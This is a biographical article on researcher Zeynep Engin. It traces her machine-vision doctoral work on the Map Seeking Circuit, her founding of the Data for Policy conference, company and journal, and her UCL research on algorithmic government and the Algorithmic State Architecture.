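# Zeynep Engin: from machine vision research to Data for Policy and digital statecraft

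## Training in mathematics and machine vision, and the move to public policy (to 2014)

Zeynep Engin is a London-based researcher who studies how governments use data and artificial intelligence (AI), and how they ought to govern both. She co-founded and directs the Digital Statecraft Academy, and she chairs Data for Policy CIC, a community interest company (a UK legal form for social enterprises) that runs a conference series she founded. She was also the founding Editor-in-Chief of *Data & Policy*, a peer-reviewed journal from Cambridge University Press. These posts are listed in her profiles from the Centre for Science and Policy, a Cambridge University body that connects researchers with officials, and ICEGOV, an electronic government conference that lists her as a keynote speaker for 2026. The two profiles share most of their sentences, so they probably come from a single text that Engin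 or her organisations supplied.

Engin began in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written out by a programmer. She specialised in pattern recognition, the automatic detection of regularities in data, such as a face in a photograph or a word in a recording. She now works on algorithmic government, the use of algorithms and AI to support or automate public services and official decisions. Data for Policy made this the theme of its 2017 conference, "Government by Algorithm?". The organisers expected great gains in efficiency but also the loss of potentially millions of jobs, and warned that constant surveillance might even threaten democracy.

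### Degrees and the doctoral thesis

According to The GovLab, a research centre at New York University, Engin took a first-class BSc in mathematics at Ankara University in Turkey, then an MSc with distinction in information engineering at City University London. She received her PhD from Imperial College London in 2009.

Her profiles describe the subject of her PhD in different but compatible ways. The GovLab gives it as "biologically plausible pattern localisation and parameter estimation on visual data", the Centre for Science and Policy and ICEGOV as "biologically inspired statistical pattern detection", and a speaker page from the design agency Nexer Digital as "Bioengineering and Computational Neuroscience". Nexer Digital names academic disciplines while the others describe a topic, and a thesis on a brain-inspired statistical method for detecting patterns could fit all three descriptions.

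The GovLab's phrase is also the exact subtitle of Engin's book *An Interdiscilinary Approach to Visual Pattern Detection* (2010) (*sic*), which came out a year after the degree. The book is therefore very likely her published thesis, though its catalogue entry does not describe it that way. None of the four profiles names her supervisor. Anil Bharath of Imperial co-wrote both vision papers that The GovLab lists under her name, one on the circuit at the centre of her doctoral work and one on matching distinctive points between two images.

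At Imperial she was also assistant coordinator of the Cognitive Systems Network, a project that brought researchers on biological cognition together with those on machine cognition. During her PhD she was a visiting scholar at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, where she worked on machine learning and signal processing, the mathematics of extracting information from measurements such as sounds and images. All four profiles mention Tokyo, but The GovLab is the only source for the network post.

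### Finding a known shape in an image

Her doctoral work addressed an old problem in computer vision. A program has a picture of an object (the template) and must find that object in a new image without knowing its position, rotation or size. The obvious method is to test every combination. With 100 possible positions, 36 rotations (one every ten degrees) and 10 sizes, that means 100 × 36 × 10 = 36,000 combinations. Each further kind of variation multiplies the total, so allowing for ten possible tilts away from the camera would bring it to 360,000.

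The Map Seeking Circuit, which D. W. Arathorn set out in a 2002 book on biological and machine vision, avoids this multiplication. *Analysis of Constrained Optimization Variants of the Map-Seeking Circuit Algorithm* formally defines the task as finding the chain of transformations, drawn from a discrete set, that makes an input image best fit a template. A simple measure of fit is correlation, which is calculated by multiplying the two images pixel by pixel and adding up the results.

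Arathorn's circuit gives each kind of transformation its own layer. The example needs a layer of 100 shifts, a layer of 36 rotations and a layer of 10 resizings, which makes 100 + 36 + 10 = 146 transformations. In outline the circuit runs like this:

1. Every transformation starts with a weight of 1.
2. The shift layer makes 100 shifted copies of the image, multiplies each by its weight and adds them all into a single blurred picture, a superposition. The rotation layer makes 36 rotated copies of that one picture and adds those together, and the size layer does the same with its 10 resizings. Rotating a sum of pictures gives the same result as summing the rotated pictures, so the final blur contains all 36,000 versions of the image, and the circuit has carried out only 146 transformations to make it.
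3. The circuit also works backwards from the template. It applies the reverse resizings and adds up the results, then does the same with the reverse rotations. What arrives at the shift layer is a superposition of 360 versions of the template.
4. Each transformation gets a score, *q*: the correlation between the picture it produced on the way forward and the template blur from the other side.
5. Within each layer the transformation with the best score keeps its weight and the others lose some. A simple rule is: new weight = old weight − *k*(1 − *q*/*q*max), with zero as the floor, where *q*max is the best score in the layer and *k* sets the speed. With *k* = 0.3 and scores of 9, 6 and 3, three weights of 1 become 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8.
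6. The circuit goes round again with the new weights. Poor candidates now add less to the blur, which sharpens the scores in every other layer. In the end one transformation survives per layer, and the survivors together give the object's position, rotation and size.

Comparing 146 with 36,000 overstates the reduction in work, because the circuit has to go round many times. Each round takes 146 forward transformations and 46 reverse ones. If twenty rounds were enough, that would make 3,840 transformations, about a ninth of the exhaustive search. The main advantage is that the work grows more slowly, since those ten tilts would add only 10 to the 146 but would multiply the exhaustive search by ten.

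In *An analysis of the Map Seeking Circuit and Monte Carlo extensions*, Engin, Ng and colleagues (2009) use the "ordering property" of superpositions to explain how superimposed images can be informative. Roughly, a template usually correlates better with a superposition that contains a copy of it than with one that doesn't. The circuit can therefore rank its candidates while they are still mixed together.

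The right answer doesn't always win, because several wrong transformations can each contribute a fragment that looks like part of the template, and together the fragments can score better than the right answer. If the template is a mug, the edge of a book shifted one way might match its side, and a lamp shifted another way might match its handle. Engin and colleagues call these combinations "collusions" and describe them as a common problem in the standard circuit. The damage is lasting because, under the rule above, a weight that has fallen to zero never recovers. Mathematicians have proved that from almost any starting point the circuit settles on either one transformation per layer or none, which they interpret as "no match", but the transformations it settles on can still be the result of a collusion.

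Arathorn meant the circuit both as engineering and as an account of how brains work. Its backward pass resembles the visual system's feedback paths, which run alongside the forward paths from the retina. The abstract of Engin's book calls the parallel search mechanism "controversial".

### The Monte Carlo version

Engin and three colleagues, all then at Imperial, presented their paper as a lecture in April 2009 at ICASSP, a large signal-processing conference. They reinterpreted the circuit as a calculation with probabilities, whereas earlier formulations had been deterministic.

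Take the score of a single shift, say ten pixels to the left. The template blur on the other side contains 360 combinations of rotation and size, so the score adds up the match over all of them:

score(shift) = sum over all rotations and sizes of [weight(rotation) × weight(size) × match(shift, rotation, size)]

Statisticians call this marginalisation. To judge how likely a position is when the rotation and size are unknown, they sum over every rotation and size, weighting each by its probability. On this reading, the circuit's weights are importance weights, which determine how much each sample counts in Monte Carlo methods (calculations by random sampling).

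The reinterpretation is useful in practice because it frees the circuit from a fixed grid. With rotations at ten-degree steps, the best available answer can be off by five degrees, and a finer grid needs more computation. A Monte Carlo method can draw its rotations at random, then draw the next batch mostly from near those with high weights. If all 36 samples end up inside one ten-degree window, they are about 0.3 degrees apart on average, with the same number of transformations per round. Engin and colleagues report that this gives finer estimates of the parameters on limited computing resources. However, if samples cluster early around a wrong angle, there may be none left near the right one.

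Engin and colleagues had a different remedy for collusions, inspired by animal vision. The circuit processes everything at once, and every extra copy in the blur adds stray fragments that can combine. Examining one candidate at a time would solve the problem but bring back the 36,000 tests. They modelled a mixture of the two approaches, which Engin calls "queuing" in the book, describing the search as becoming serial "by a small amount". She draws a rough comparison with attention in primates, whose visual systems also combine a broad parallel sweep with a narrower focus. According to the book's abstract, queuing "increases the performance considerably", but neither abstract gives a figure, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

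### The London Centre for Social Studies and Cambridge

Engin was a director of the London Centre for Social Studies (LCSS) from 2010 to 2015. The centre, which a group of academics founded in 2004 as an independent non-profit organisation, applies social science to subjects such as migration, education, gender and social cohesion. It holds lectures and roundtables, writes policy papers and runs community projects, the larger ones with support from the Big Lottery Fund and others.

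According to the GovLab, she hosted research and policy meetings there on social problems, led training for early-career researchers, and led community projects that campaigned for greater social mobility through education and professional development. The London Centre for Social Studies' *Roundtable Discussion with Mr Kemal Yurtnac* (2012) lists Engin, without a job title, among the centre's participants at a meeting that June with the head of the Turkish government's department for Turkish communities abroad. The twenty guests discussed academic links between Britain and Turkey, how to help postgraduates on Turkish government funding settle into British universities, and the needs of students in Britain whose families had come from Turkey and Northern Cyprus.

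She also convened the centre's Public Policy Platform. According to the London Centre for Social Studies' *LCSS Public Policy Platform Launched*, it started at the end of 2013 to bring policy makers, academics and students together for roundtables, informal debates and community projects. Its first roundtable was on foreign policy-making in Britain and the role of institutional power. The platform's stated purpose was public policy in general, with an emphasis on the difficulties of particular sections of society, and the announcement does not mention data or algorithms.

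The announcement does not mention Engin either, and the evidence for both her directorship and her role as convenor comes from The GovLab's profile. The affiliation itself has outside support from Rodger (2015), a policy intern who reported on the first Data for Policy conference for the Centre for Science and Policy and introduced her as "of the London Centre for Social Studies". Together with the 2012 roundtable, this places her at the London centre near both ends of the period she claims.

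Engin returned to computing in the academic year 2014-15 as a visiting researcher at the Computer Laboratory, the University of Cambridge's computer science department. Again, The GovLab is the only source for the post, though the Centre for Science and Policy mentions fellowships and research posts at Cambridge in general terms. *Policy-Making in the Big Data Era*, a call for papers on the website of C2D3, Cambridge's centre for data-driven research, lists the Laboratory and the LCSS platform among the supporters of the 2015 conference. She convened the conference with Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge professor.

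None of Engin's profiles explains why she changed fields. The later ones present her career as one continuous span of more than twenty years in AI, from theoretical machine learning to the design of governance systems, and pass over her years at a social science centre. The closest thing to a rationale is in the 2015 call for the conference, which describes policy domains as "very complex, high-dimensional" and full of uncertainty, and proposes that data from sensors and electronic devices could improve decisions. The abstract of Engin's book uses a similar phrase, "a high dimensional search space", for the difficulty with images. The similarity does not establish that she saw the conference as the old problem in a new setting, because a committee issued the call, and its subject was what large-scale data could do for policy-making, not why any of the organisers had entered the field. The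 dates do show that Engin had spent about four years in social policy before she took the post at the Computer Laboratory.

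## Founding and running Data for Policy and its journal (2014 to 2026)

Data for Policy began in October 2014, around the start of Engin's year as a visitor at the Cambridge Computer Laboratory. Its first conference took place in Cambridge in 2015, and some profiles, including the Centre for Science and Policy's, date the founding to that year.

The main history of the project is *Unleashing collective intelligence for public decision-making* (2024) by Engin, Gardner and colleagues. Four of its five authors helped run the conference or its company, and the fifth worked for the journal's publisher. Its dates and figures therefore come from the organisers, as does the conclusion that they have established a distinct field of study.

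The founders saw that governments had plenty of data and steadily better ways of analysing it, but often made decisions without them. Engin and her co-authors suggest this may be because some public bodies can't access the data, some adopt technology later or less well than others, and bodies that share a decision may differ in priorities and skills. They cite earlier policy research for this gap between available data and its use, but don't measure it themselves. The founders chose a broad name so that the subject wouldn't belong to any one discipline or sector. They also wanted methods for bringing findings into policy while being open about how uncertain and imperfect the data were.

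### Ten conferences

The 2015 theme was big data, meaning data sets too large or fast-moving for conventional tools, and the programme already included privacy, security and ethics. In 2016 the organisers widened the subject to data science and moved away from the idea, popular a few years earlier, that enough data would make theory unnecessary. The 2017 meeting, "Government by Algorithm?", discussed job losses and the hierarchical structure of government, which the organisers thought automation might upset.

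There was no conference in 2018. The 2019 conference, on digital trust and personal data, came a year after the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. Speakers discussed automated decisions on hiring, criminal sentencing, loans and insurance, as well as mass surveillance and the manipulation of voters. The organisers also wanted to discuss the opposite worry, that public bodies would do harm by adopting data science too slowly.

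The pandemic moved the 2020 and 2021 conferences online and shifted discussion from methods and processes to particular social problems, first Covid-19 and then the United Nations' development goals. In 2022 the organisers tried a regional model, with meetings in Hong Kong, Seattle and Brussels, because they saw different digital cultures in China, the United States and Europe.

Energy use came up in 2019, over Bitcoin, and again in 2024. According to the conference's *Book of Abstract* (2024), Engin chaired a session on making digitalisation environmentally sustainable, organised with UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body.

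Two papers in Data & Policy's *Data for Policy Proceedings 2025* bear on the founding complaint. One uses a literature review and a case study of Germany to examine digital twins, computer models that mirror a real system such as a city's traffic. It found that governments pay for a good deal of research on digital twins but seldom use them, least of all in the German federal ministries. This is the same gap as in 2014, with a newer technology. The other paper describes a different problem. Researchers searched documents and video recordings of council and committee meetings in a large Dutch city from 2016 to 2023 for political debate about the data systems used in welfare and employment services. They found little, and most of it came after a scandal or outside criticism. Getting more data into government would not fix this, because the city was already using the technology and its elected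 politicians were hardly discussing it.

The tenth edition took place at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona on 8–10 September 2026, under the title "Governance of/with AI: Implications for Data, Infrastructure, and Tech Sovereignty". Tech sovereignty is a country's control over the digital systems it depends on. Alberto Gago Fernández, who directs Spain's AI supervision agency, was one of the keynote speakers, and some participants visited the Barcelona Supercomputing Center beforehand. The Digital Statecraft Academy also ran a track.

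The themes move from how data could help government, to what algorithms might do to citizens, and then to who controls the AI that governments now use. They are a fair record of this community's concerns but weaker evidence about governments, because the organisers set each theme after consulting their own committees and earlier participants.

By June 2023 the series had received 650 submissions from 1,530 authors in 73 countries. These figures include rejected papers and their authors. Engin and colleagues say that each of the first seven conferences had more than 200 delegates and more than 100 presentations. That makes over 700 presentations, more than the number of submissions, so they probably include invited talks and panels. For Barcelona, Data for Policy (2026) reports about 200 participants from 44 countries and 123 research contributions. On the organisers' figures, attendance has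 stayed roughly level, and the conference remains a medium-sized international academic meeting.

### The six focus areas

Since 2021 the journal has sorted its contributions into six areas, which the conference also uses for its tracks. The areas cut across policy sectors, so a paper on hospitals and a paper on policing can belong to the same area.

1. *Digital and data-driven transformations in governance* covers how institutions, services and democratic participation change. Boniface and colleagues, for example, proposed a "Social Data Foundation" through which citizens, service providers and researchers would share data under common rules.
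2. *Technologies and analytics* covers the tools. Simonofski and colleagues studied how to detect fraud with advanced analytics while staying within the law.
3. *Policy and literacy for data* deals with the rules for data and technology, and with public understanding of them.
4. *Ethics, equity and trustworthiness* includes bias, privacy and consent. Biddle and colleagues tracked how trust in the handling of data changed during the pandemic, and which groups trusted least.
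5. *Algorithmic governance* is about algorithms that take part in governing.
6. *Global challenges and dynamic threats* takes in pandemics, migration, climate and security.

The third and fifth areas are easy to confuse. A law that limits how a welfare office may use an algorithm belongs under "policy and literacy", because people are governing the algorithm. A study of the effects of using the algorithm to help decide who gets the benefit belongs under "algorithmic governance". The "of/with" in the Barcelona title marks this distinction. Engin and colleagues complain that debates in both areas are dominated by lawyers and policy specialists with a limited understanding of the engineering, while technical researchers fix single problems, such as unfair outputs, without addressing government as a whole.

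### The company

The conference had no company of its own for its first three years. Data for Policy C.I.C. was incorporated on 14 February 2018, according to the official UK register (Companies House, *Company Overview for DATA FOR POLICY C.I.C. (11206791)*). The company is limited by guarantee and has no share capital, so it has no shareholders.

It is also a community interest company, or CIC. The UK Third Sector Database's *TCSS Board of Directors Guidance* explains that a CIC uses its assets and profits for the good of a community and must pass a legal test of community benefit. An "asset lock" stops the people behind it from taking its value for themselves, and a public official, the CIC Regulator, oversees the sector. A CIC can still trade and pay staff.

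Engin is the founding director and chair. A copy of the company's filings from December 2025, Endole's *Data For Policy C.I.C*, lists four other directors:

- Emily Gardner, a researcher who has also managed the journal's editorial community
- Jon Crowcroft, Engin's co-convenor in 2015
- Stefaan Verhulst, a data governance researcher at New York University
- David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London

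Philip Treleaven of University College London (UCL), the computer scientist Anthony Finkelstein and Anil Bharath, Engin's co-author on the vision papers, left the board on 1 September 2024. Verhulst joined it on 17 September.

Engin is the company's only "person with significant control", so none of her fellow directors has the same formal power over it. UK law uses the term for anyone who holds more than a quarter of the votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or has significant influence or control in some other way. Endole's summary does not show which of these applies to her.

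The company is very small, with two employees in the year to February 2025. Its cash fell over that year from about £108,600 to £21,000, but what it owed also fell, by about £68,900. Net assets, the better measure, fell from about £33,700 to £15,700. That is a small reserve for an organisation that runs an international conference, and volunteers, host universities and the publisher presumably do much of the work.

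### Partners and funders

Some outside money and support comes from what Data for Policy calls "sustainer partners". The website of its journal, Data & Policy, has two undated lists of them. Both include the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and the Office for National Statistics, which produces the UK's official figures. The third partner listed is the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation on the submissions page and UCL on the partnerships page. The lists may date from different years.

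The partnerships support both the conference and the journal. For example, they help authors who have no grant, and no university agreement with the publisher, to publish open access, so anyone can read their articles free. Without this help, a charge to authors could exclude the people the organisers say they want to reach.

The Gates Foundation became involved in 2022, through a programme to bring in regions that rarely featured in the debate. The programme started with sub-Saharan Africa and focused on agriculture, food security and adapting to climate change. The organisers wanted African researchers to shape the wider discussion as well as learn from it.

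The Centre for Science and Policy also names UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, and the European Commission as supporters of Engin's work in general, but doesn't link either to Data for Policy. None of these sources gives the size of a grant, and the company's accounts don't report turnover, so they don't show how much the series has depended on any one backer.

Data for Policy thanks Cambridge University Press, *Data & Policy* and the Digital Statecraft Academy as partner organisations for its 2026 meeting. Engin edits *Data & Policy* and co-founded the Academy.

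### The journal and its three editors

Before 2019, authors could post their conference papers in a community collection on Zenodo, an open online repository, but the community had no peer-reviewed outlet of its own. In 2019, Engin, Crowcroft and Verhulst launched one, *Data & Policy*, with Cambridge University Press and wrote its opening editorial together. They called for a "consistent, symmetrical approach" to policy and data, in which researchers would treat each as a system and study how the two affect one another. Researchers studying hospital waiting lists, for instance, would examine both how the figures change policy and how policy changes what hospitals record.

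Data & Policy also takes submissions from outside the conference. In *Preparing your materials*, the journal asks every author for a 120-word statement of what the work means for policymakers, in language a broad audience can follow. Besides research articles, it publishes "translational" articles about moving knowledge between research and practice.

Crowcroft, who co-founded the conference, has a background in computer networks. He is professor of communications systems at Cambridge and also belongs to the Alan Turing Institute. Verhulst's background is in policy. According to the author's note in his *The Case for Strategic Data Stewardship*, he co-founded The DataTank and The GovLab, a centre at New York University, and is the main lecturer at an academy for data stewards, who arrange for an organisation's data to be reused responsibly. He sat on the conference's organising committee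 before joining the company's board.

Both men chaired the Barcelona conference with Engin. It is less clear how the three divide the daily work, though Engin drafted the 2024 history and the others reviewed and edited it. The collaboration now extends to the Academy. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists it as an affiliation for Engin, Crowcroft, Verhulst, Hand and Treleaven.

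Since 2023 the conference and the journal have reviewed full papers together. An author submits once, through the journal's system, and at least two reviewers read the paper. Review is single-blind, meaning the reviewers know who wrote the paper but the author doesn't learn who they are. Under Data & Policy's *Instructions for peer reviewers*, the journal's decision to accept or reject a paper also applies to the conference.

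This saves authors a second round of review and gives a conference paper the standing of a journal article. But the conference and the journal have somewhat different criteria. Reviewers must judge both whether a paper is technically sound and whether it is fresh and likely to start a debate, and they have to meet the conference's deadline. A provocative but unfinished argument might deserve a hearing at the conference before it is ready for the journal, but under a joint decision it is accepted for both or neither. Its authors can instead submit and present an extended abstract, then send the journal a full paper later.

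Engin's profiles call her the "founding" Editor-in-Chief of Data & Policy, and the journal's home page still lists her as an editor, alongside Crowcroft and Verhulst. Committees for the six areas handle manuscripts and provide reviews, but the three Editors-in-Chief keep "final approval of all decisions", according to the journal's editorial page.

### Publishing in her own journal

That power is awkward when the author is one of the three. The clearest case is Engin and Hand's *Towards Adaptive Categories* (2025), a commentary on regulating AI agents that appeared in *Data & Policy* in 2026. Its declaration of interests states that Engin is an Editor-in-Chief of the journal and founding director of Data for Policy CIC, that Hand is also a director of the company, and that the company gives the journal editorial support.

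The declaration discloses Hand's link as well as Engin's, so the authors did not hide the connection. The journal reasonably states in its guidance that a competing interest does not by itself mean the work is compromised. The asset lock limits what either author could gain financially through the company, so any benefit is more likely to be reputational.

The declaration does not identify who handled the paper. The journal requires one from every author before peer review can start, so its presence is not evidence of special precautions. Engin and Hand thank anonymous reviewers for comments that substantially improved the text, which is evidence that review took place. But under single-blind review, those reviewers would normally have known they were assessing an Editor-in-Chief. If they came from the area committees, they were also assessing someone who helped appoint them.

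It would also not be enough for Engin to stand aside. Data & Policy's *Reviewer guidelines* allow an associate editor to handle a research article and recommend a decision, but the recommendation goes to the Editors-in-Chief. The other two Editors-in-Chief, Crowcroft and Verhulst, sit on the company's board with both authors and have written papers with Engin. Someone outside that group would have had to make the decision for it to be properly independent, and the commentary doesn't say whether that happened.

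The journal has been more open about this before. The 2024 history, which all three editors co-wrote, includes a note on its provenance and names its seven reviewers. Six worked on the journal's area committees. The seventh, Matteo Fontana, then affiliated with the European Commission, gave an outside view. This was hardly independent review either, but the disclosure let readers judge how independent it was. A similar note on the commentary, naming the editor who made the decision, would have resolved most of the question.

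The commentary makes a theoretical argument and reports no new data, so readers can test its reasoning for themselves. The conflict of interest matters more to readers who treat publication as a sign of outside approval, because an article in *Data & Policy* is weaker evidence of that approval than the same article would be in a journal Engin did not help to run.

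## Research at UCL on algorithmic government (mid-2010s to early 2025)

While Engin was building the conference and the journal, she also held a research post in UCL's computer science department. The GovLab's *Zeynep Engin*, an undated profile, gives her title as honorary Senior Research Associate. It describes her years at the London Centre for Social Studies as over, so it dates from 2015 or later. Honorary posts at British universities are usually unpaid, and the profile mentions no salaried one.

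Three papers by Engin and colleagues list UCL Computer Science as one of her affiliations: their April 2024 history of Data for Policy, *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, March 2025), and their July 2026 paper on digital statecraft. None states her rank, so they don't show whether the honorary post changed.

The 2024 history also lists UCL's Institute of Child Health as one of Engin's affiliations, which may well be a mistake. The journal gave Engin and her co-author Emily Gardner the same block of affiliations, with several institutions run together. The child health post may be Gardner's alone, as Engin's profiles never mention child health.

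Engin has also been a Policy Fellow at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. The GovLab lists the fellowship as current, but the Centre now calls her an alumna, and neither gives dates.

Her own links with the Alan Turing Institute consist of support and joint work, with no sign that she held a post there. The centre names the institute among the supporters of her work, and Nexer Digital credits it with "recognition and support" for projects she led. In 2023 the institute published a report on connecting digital twins that she wrote with four others. Slides she co-wrote in June 2019 include a page headed "ATI Presentation", which may refer to a talk at the institute. Crowcroft listed the institute as an affiliation on both the 2024 and 2025 papers, but Engin did not.

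Her most regular collaborator at UCL was Philip Treleaven, a computer scientist in the same department and, until 2024, a fellow director of Data for Policy CIC. They published together in 2019, 2020, 2025 and 2026.

### The 2019 review

Engin and Treleaven (2019), in *Algorithmic Government*, reviewed the automation that governments around the world were introducing. The article came out in *The Computer Journal* two years after the Data for Policy conference on "Government by Algorithm?". It uses a simple taxonomy of government services to organise the survey, and covers four groups of technology:

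- artificial intelligence
- the Internet of Things, meaning sensors and devices that report over a network
- big data, with analytics that predict events or people's behaviour
- blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep, so that no single one can quietly alter it

From these, Engin and Treleaven drew a list of possible systems. Chatbots would answer the public, and "robo-advisors" would help civil servants. Sensors and blockchain would let officials manage national infrastructure in real time. Software would check that people and firms followed regulations, courts would settle disputes online, and public records would move to blockchain.

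The most radical proposal was to write laws as smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run automatically once their conditions are met. This would suit a law that pays parents £25 a week for each child under 16, because the program needs only a date of birth and a bank account. It would not work for a law that requires a landlord to act "reasonably", which someone has to judge. Even the child payment could go wrong, because the program would send the money before anyone could object to a false date of birth.

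Engin and Treleaven expected these technologies to "revolutionize government" and create a new generation of GovTech start-ups, companies that sell technology to the public sector. They thought the effect would be much greater than in any other sector because every person and institution depends on government. This dependence is a good reason to think automation would matter a great deal if it came, but it doesn't show that automation would come quickly. They were also trying to recruit computer scientists to work with government, which they described as potentially both the major client for the new technologies and their public champion.

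### How far the forecast had come by 2026

The four country studies in the 2025 paper by Engin and colleagues provide a rough check on the list.

| Proposed in 2019 | Examples in the 2025 country studies |
|---|---|
| Chatbots for the public | No named chatbot; Singapore's LifeSG app tailors services to events in a person's life |
| Advisers for civil servants | British tools that search legislation and process responses to public consultations |
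| Real-time infrastructure | Singapore's traffic signals, which adjust to current conditions |
| Automated compliance | Singapore's tax system, which assesses risk and routes cases |
| Online courts | Estonian software that sorts and routes cases, with judges in charge |
| Records on blockchain | None |
| Laws as smart contracts | None |

The studies are short, so a gap in the table doesn't prove that a country lacks the technology. But it is fairly clear that governments have adopted software that sorts, checks and assists, while the blockchain proposals have left little trace, even in Engin's later work. The 2019 abstract doesn't mention large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, but by 2024 Engin and colleagues saw enormous potential in them for drafting policy documents and answering citizens' questions.

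Other accounts suggest the same. In *AI in UK Public Services*, an undated blog post, Chichet, a French policy professional, says algorithms already support core public functions such as identifying fraud. She worries that they change which cases officials see first and which decisions people can easily contest. In *Algorithmic Government*, a discussion paper from New Zealand's Maxim Institute, Henderson and Scrimgeour (2026) ask whether government will need fewer public servants and MPs as machines match human intelligence, though they call the question "slightly futuristic".

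Much government work could still be automated. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), a study from the Alan Turing Institute, counts about 143 million complex but repetitive transactions a year in British government. Saving one minute on each would free about 2.4 million hours. The study doesn't measure how much of this work departments have automated.

Engin has become more guarded. In July 2026 she and colleagues still cited the 2019 article for the benefits of automation, which they said were "not marginal gains". But they added that public bodies often lack the knowledge and infrastructure to use these tools while private companies adopt them readily, which moves governing functions away from accountable institutions. They also wrote that greater efficiency can't settle who is responsible for an algorithmic decision. The 2019 abstract mentions neither problem. Scholars of digital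 government have also cited the article as an example of how research on the subject is scattered across law and computing, without testing its forecast.

### Cities, and how to assess an algorithm

*Data-driven urban management* (Engin, van Dijk and colleagues, 2020) extended the same interest in evidence and automation to running cities. Its seven authors included Treleaven and the urban researchers Michael Batty, Paul Longley and Alan Penn. Engin later cited it when writing about delivering services, monitoring public infrastructure and supporting civil servants, so it overlaps a good deal with the 2019 review.

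The review was enthusiastic but left open how to tell whether an automated decision was safe to use. Engin worked on this problem with Adriano Koshiyama. In a set of slides titled *Algorithm Impact Assessment*, Koshiyama and Engin (2019) proposed judging systems on three qualities. A robust system works reliably and withstands attack, a fair one doesn't mistreat particular groups, and an explainable one makes decisions that its users and developers can understand.

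Koshiyama and Engin's main tool was a one-page "canvas" with ten boxes, adapted from a planning sheet for machine learning projects that includes a question about what value the predictions will bring. Their version has questions about how the decisions will affect people's prospects, what happens to people when a prediction is wrong, whether they know their data is being collected, and how the team will monitor the system after launch.

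The slides include formulas for fairness, and two of them can give conflicting results for the same system. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and the bank lends to exactly the 60 men and 40 women who would repay.

- *Statistical parity* compares approval rates: 40% − 60% = −20 percentage points. The bank looks unfair to women.
- *Average odds difference* compares two rates between the groups, the share of good borrowers the bank approves and the share of bad borrowers it approves, and averages the two gaps. The bank approves every good borrower and no bad ones in both groups, so the result is ½ × (0 + 0) = 0. The bank looks fair.

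Koshiyama and Engin trace the disagreement to two views of the data. The second test makes sense if the data measure people's abilities correctly. But if the data carry the effects of past discrimination, equal treatment on paper may preserve it, and the first test is better. Koshiyama and Engin ask assessors to adopt an adequate working definition of fairness but don't choose one for them. The choice is political, so leaving it to assessors is reasonable, but a department could then pick whichever test it passes. The slides report no trial of the canvas on a government system.

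### The Algorithmic State Architecture

By 2025 Engin had moved from studying individual systems to studying how they fit together. The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA) treats a state's digital systems as four connected layers. Engin led the paper's conception, analysis and first draft. Crowcroft, Treleaven and David Hand reviewed and edited it, and Crowcroft also helped with the method.

The idea comes partly from computer networks, where engineers divide communication into layers so that they can change one without rebuilding the rest. Engin and colleagues argue that research and policy usually treat the four parts of digital government separately. A ministry may then buy an advanced algorithm that its data can't support. From the bottom up, the layers are:

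1. **Digital public infrastructure**, the shared systems that everything else uses, such as digital identity, payments and the exchange of records between agencies. Old computer systems and security weaknesses are typical problems.
2. **Data for policy**, which collects and analyses data to inform decisions. It includes official statistics and predictive models, and suffers from missing data, bias and limits on what privacy allows.
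3. **Algorithmic government**, which uses those data to support or automate official decisions. It needs human oversight, explanations, and an easy way to hand unusual cases to a person.
4. **GovTech**, the websites, apps and other services that people use, often built with private companies. Some people can't or won't use them, and governments can come to depend on their suppliers.

Each layer supports the one above, and what users need from services shapes the infrastructure at the bottom. A service can also skip layers. For example, a payment app can use the identity system directly, without any sophisticated analysis in between.

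The second layer has the same name as the company that Engin chairs, Data for Policy CIC. She, Crowcroft and Hand all list the company as an affiliation, yet the paper declares no interests. This is minor, since the affiliations are visible and the World Bank also uses the phrase "data for policy", but a fuller declaration would have been better.

### One benefit claim through the layers

A hypothetical example shows how a fault spreads. A woman earns £800 a month and claims a benefit worth £600, less 50p for every pound she earns above £400. She should receive £600 − 0.5 × (£800 − £400) = £400.

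The error starts in the infrastructure, where the identity system matches wages to people by name and date of birth and attaches another woman's £700 wage to her record. In the data layer, a program adds the two wages and reports an income of £1,500. Because that is an ordinary income, a check for missing or impossible values does not catch the error.

The decision algorithm then applies the rule correctly to the wrong figure: 600 − 0.5 × (1,500 − 400) = £50. A second program detects that she declared £800 and marks her as a possible fraudster. The app then shows her the £50 result, quickly and in clear English.

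She has lost £350 a month, although three of the four layers did what their designers intended. An audit of the algorithm alone would clear it. If a caseworker corrects the payment but nobody repairs the match, the same thing will happen next month. The fraud marker can also affect the lower layers, because if the department trains a new model on past markers, the model will learn to flag honest people in her position. With 2 million claimants and one false match in every thousand, 2,000 people would have this problem.

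Engin and colleagues call this "constraint propagation", and it is the best argument for their framework. Someone has to be responsible for the whole path of a decision as well as for each system on it. The framework also provides for handing unusual cases to a person, but that would not be enough here because the software would not flag the woman's income as unusual.

### Governing by algorithms and governing with them

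The paper also distinguishes ways that people and algorithms can share a decision. In government *by* algorithms, the system has much of the decision-making power and people mostly supervise. The paper's example is predictive policing software that decides where patrols go. In government *with* algorithms, each side contributes what it does best. A planning system might model the effects of a new road while planners weigh the results alongside other concerns.

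The authors add government *through* algorithms, in which software carries out narrow tasks under close human direction, and government *of* algorithms, the rules for the whole arrangement, such as the EU's AI Act.

In the benefit case, a department governs by algorithm if the software sets the award and an official only looks it over. It governs with the algorithm if the official sees both wages, can ask whether they belong to the same person, and then sets the award.

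The difference can disappear in practice. An official with 200 cases a day may approve whatever is on the screen, and then the department is governing by algorithm, whatever its official procedures are. Telling the two apart requires knowing how often officials change the software's answer and whether they are right when they do. The paper's four categories describe how decision-making power is shared but include no such measure.

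### Evidence from four countries

Engin and colleagues applied the framework to Estonia, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom. Estonia and Singapore did best. Estonia built its infrastructure first. Its X-Road system lets separate government databases exchange records. Estonia also stores copies of vital data in data centres in allied countries in case of disruption. Its employment service uses over 100,000 client records to predict people's routes back into work. Singapore developed several layers at once under strong central coordination and kept much of the technical expertise inside government.

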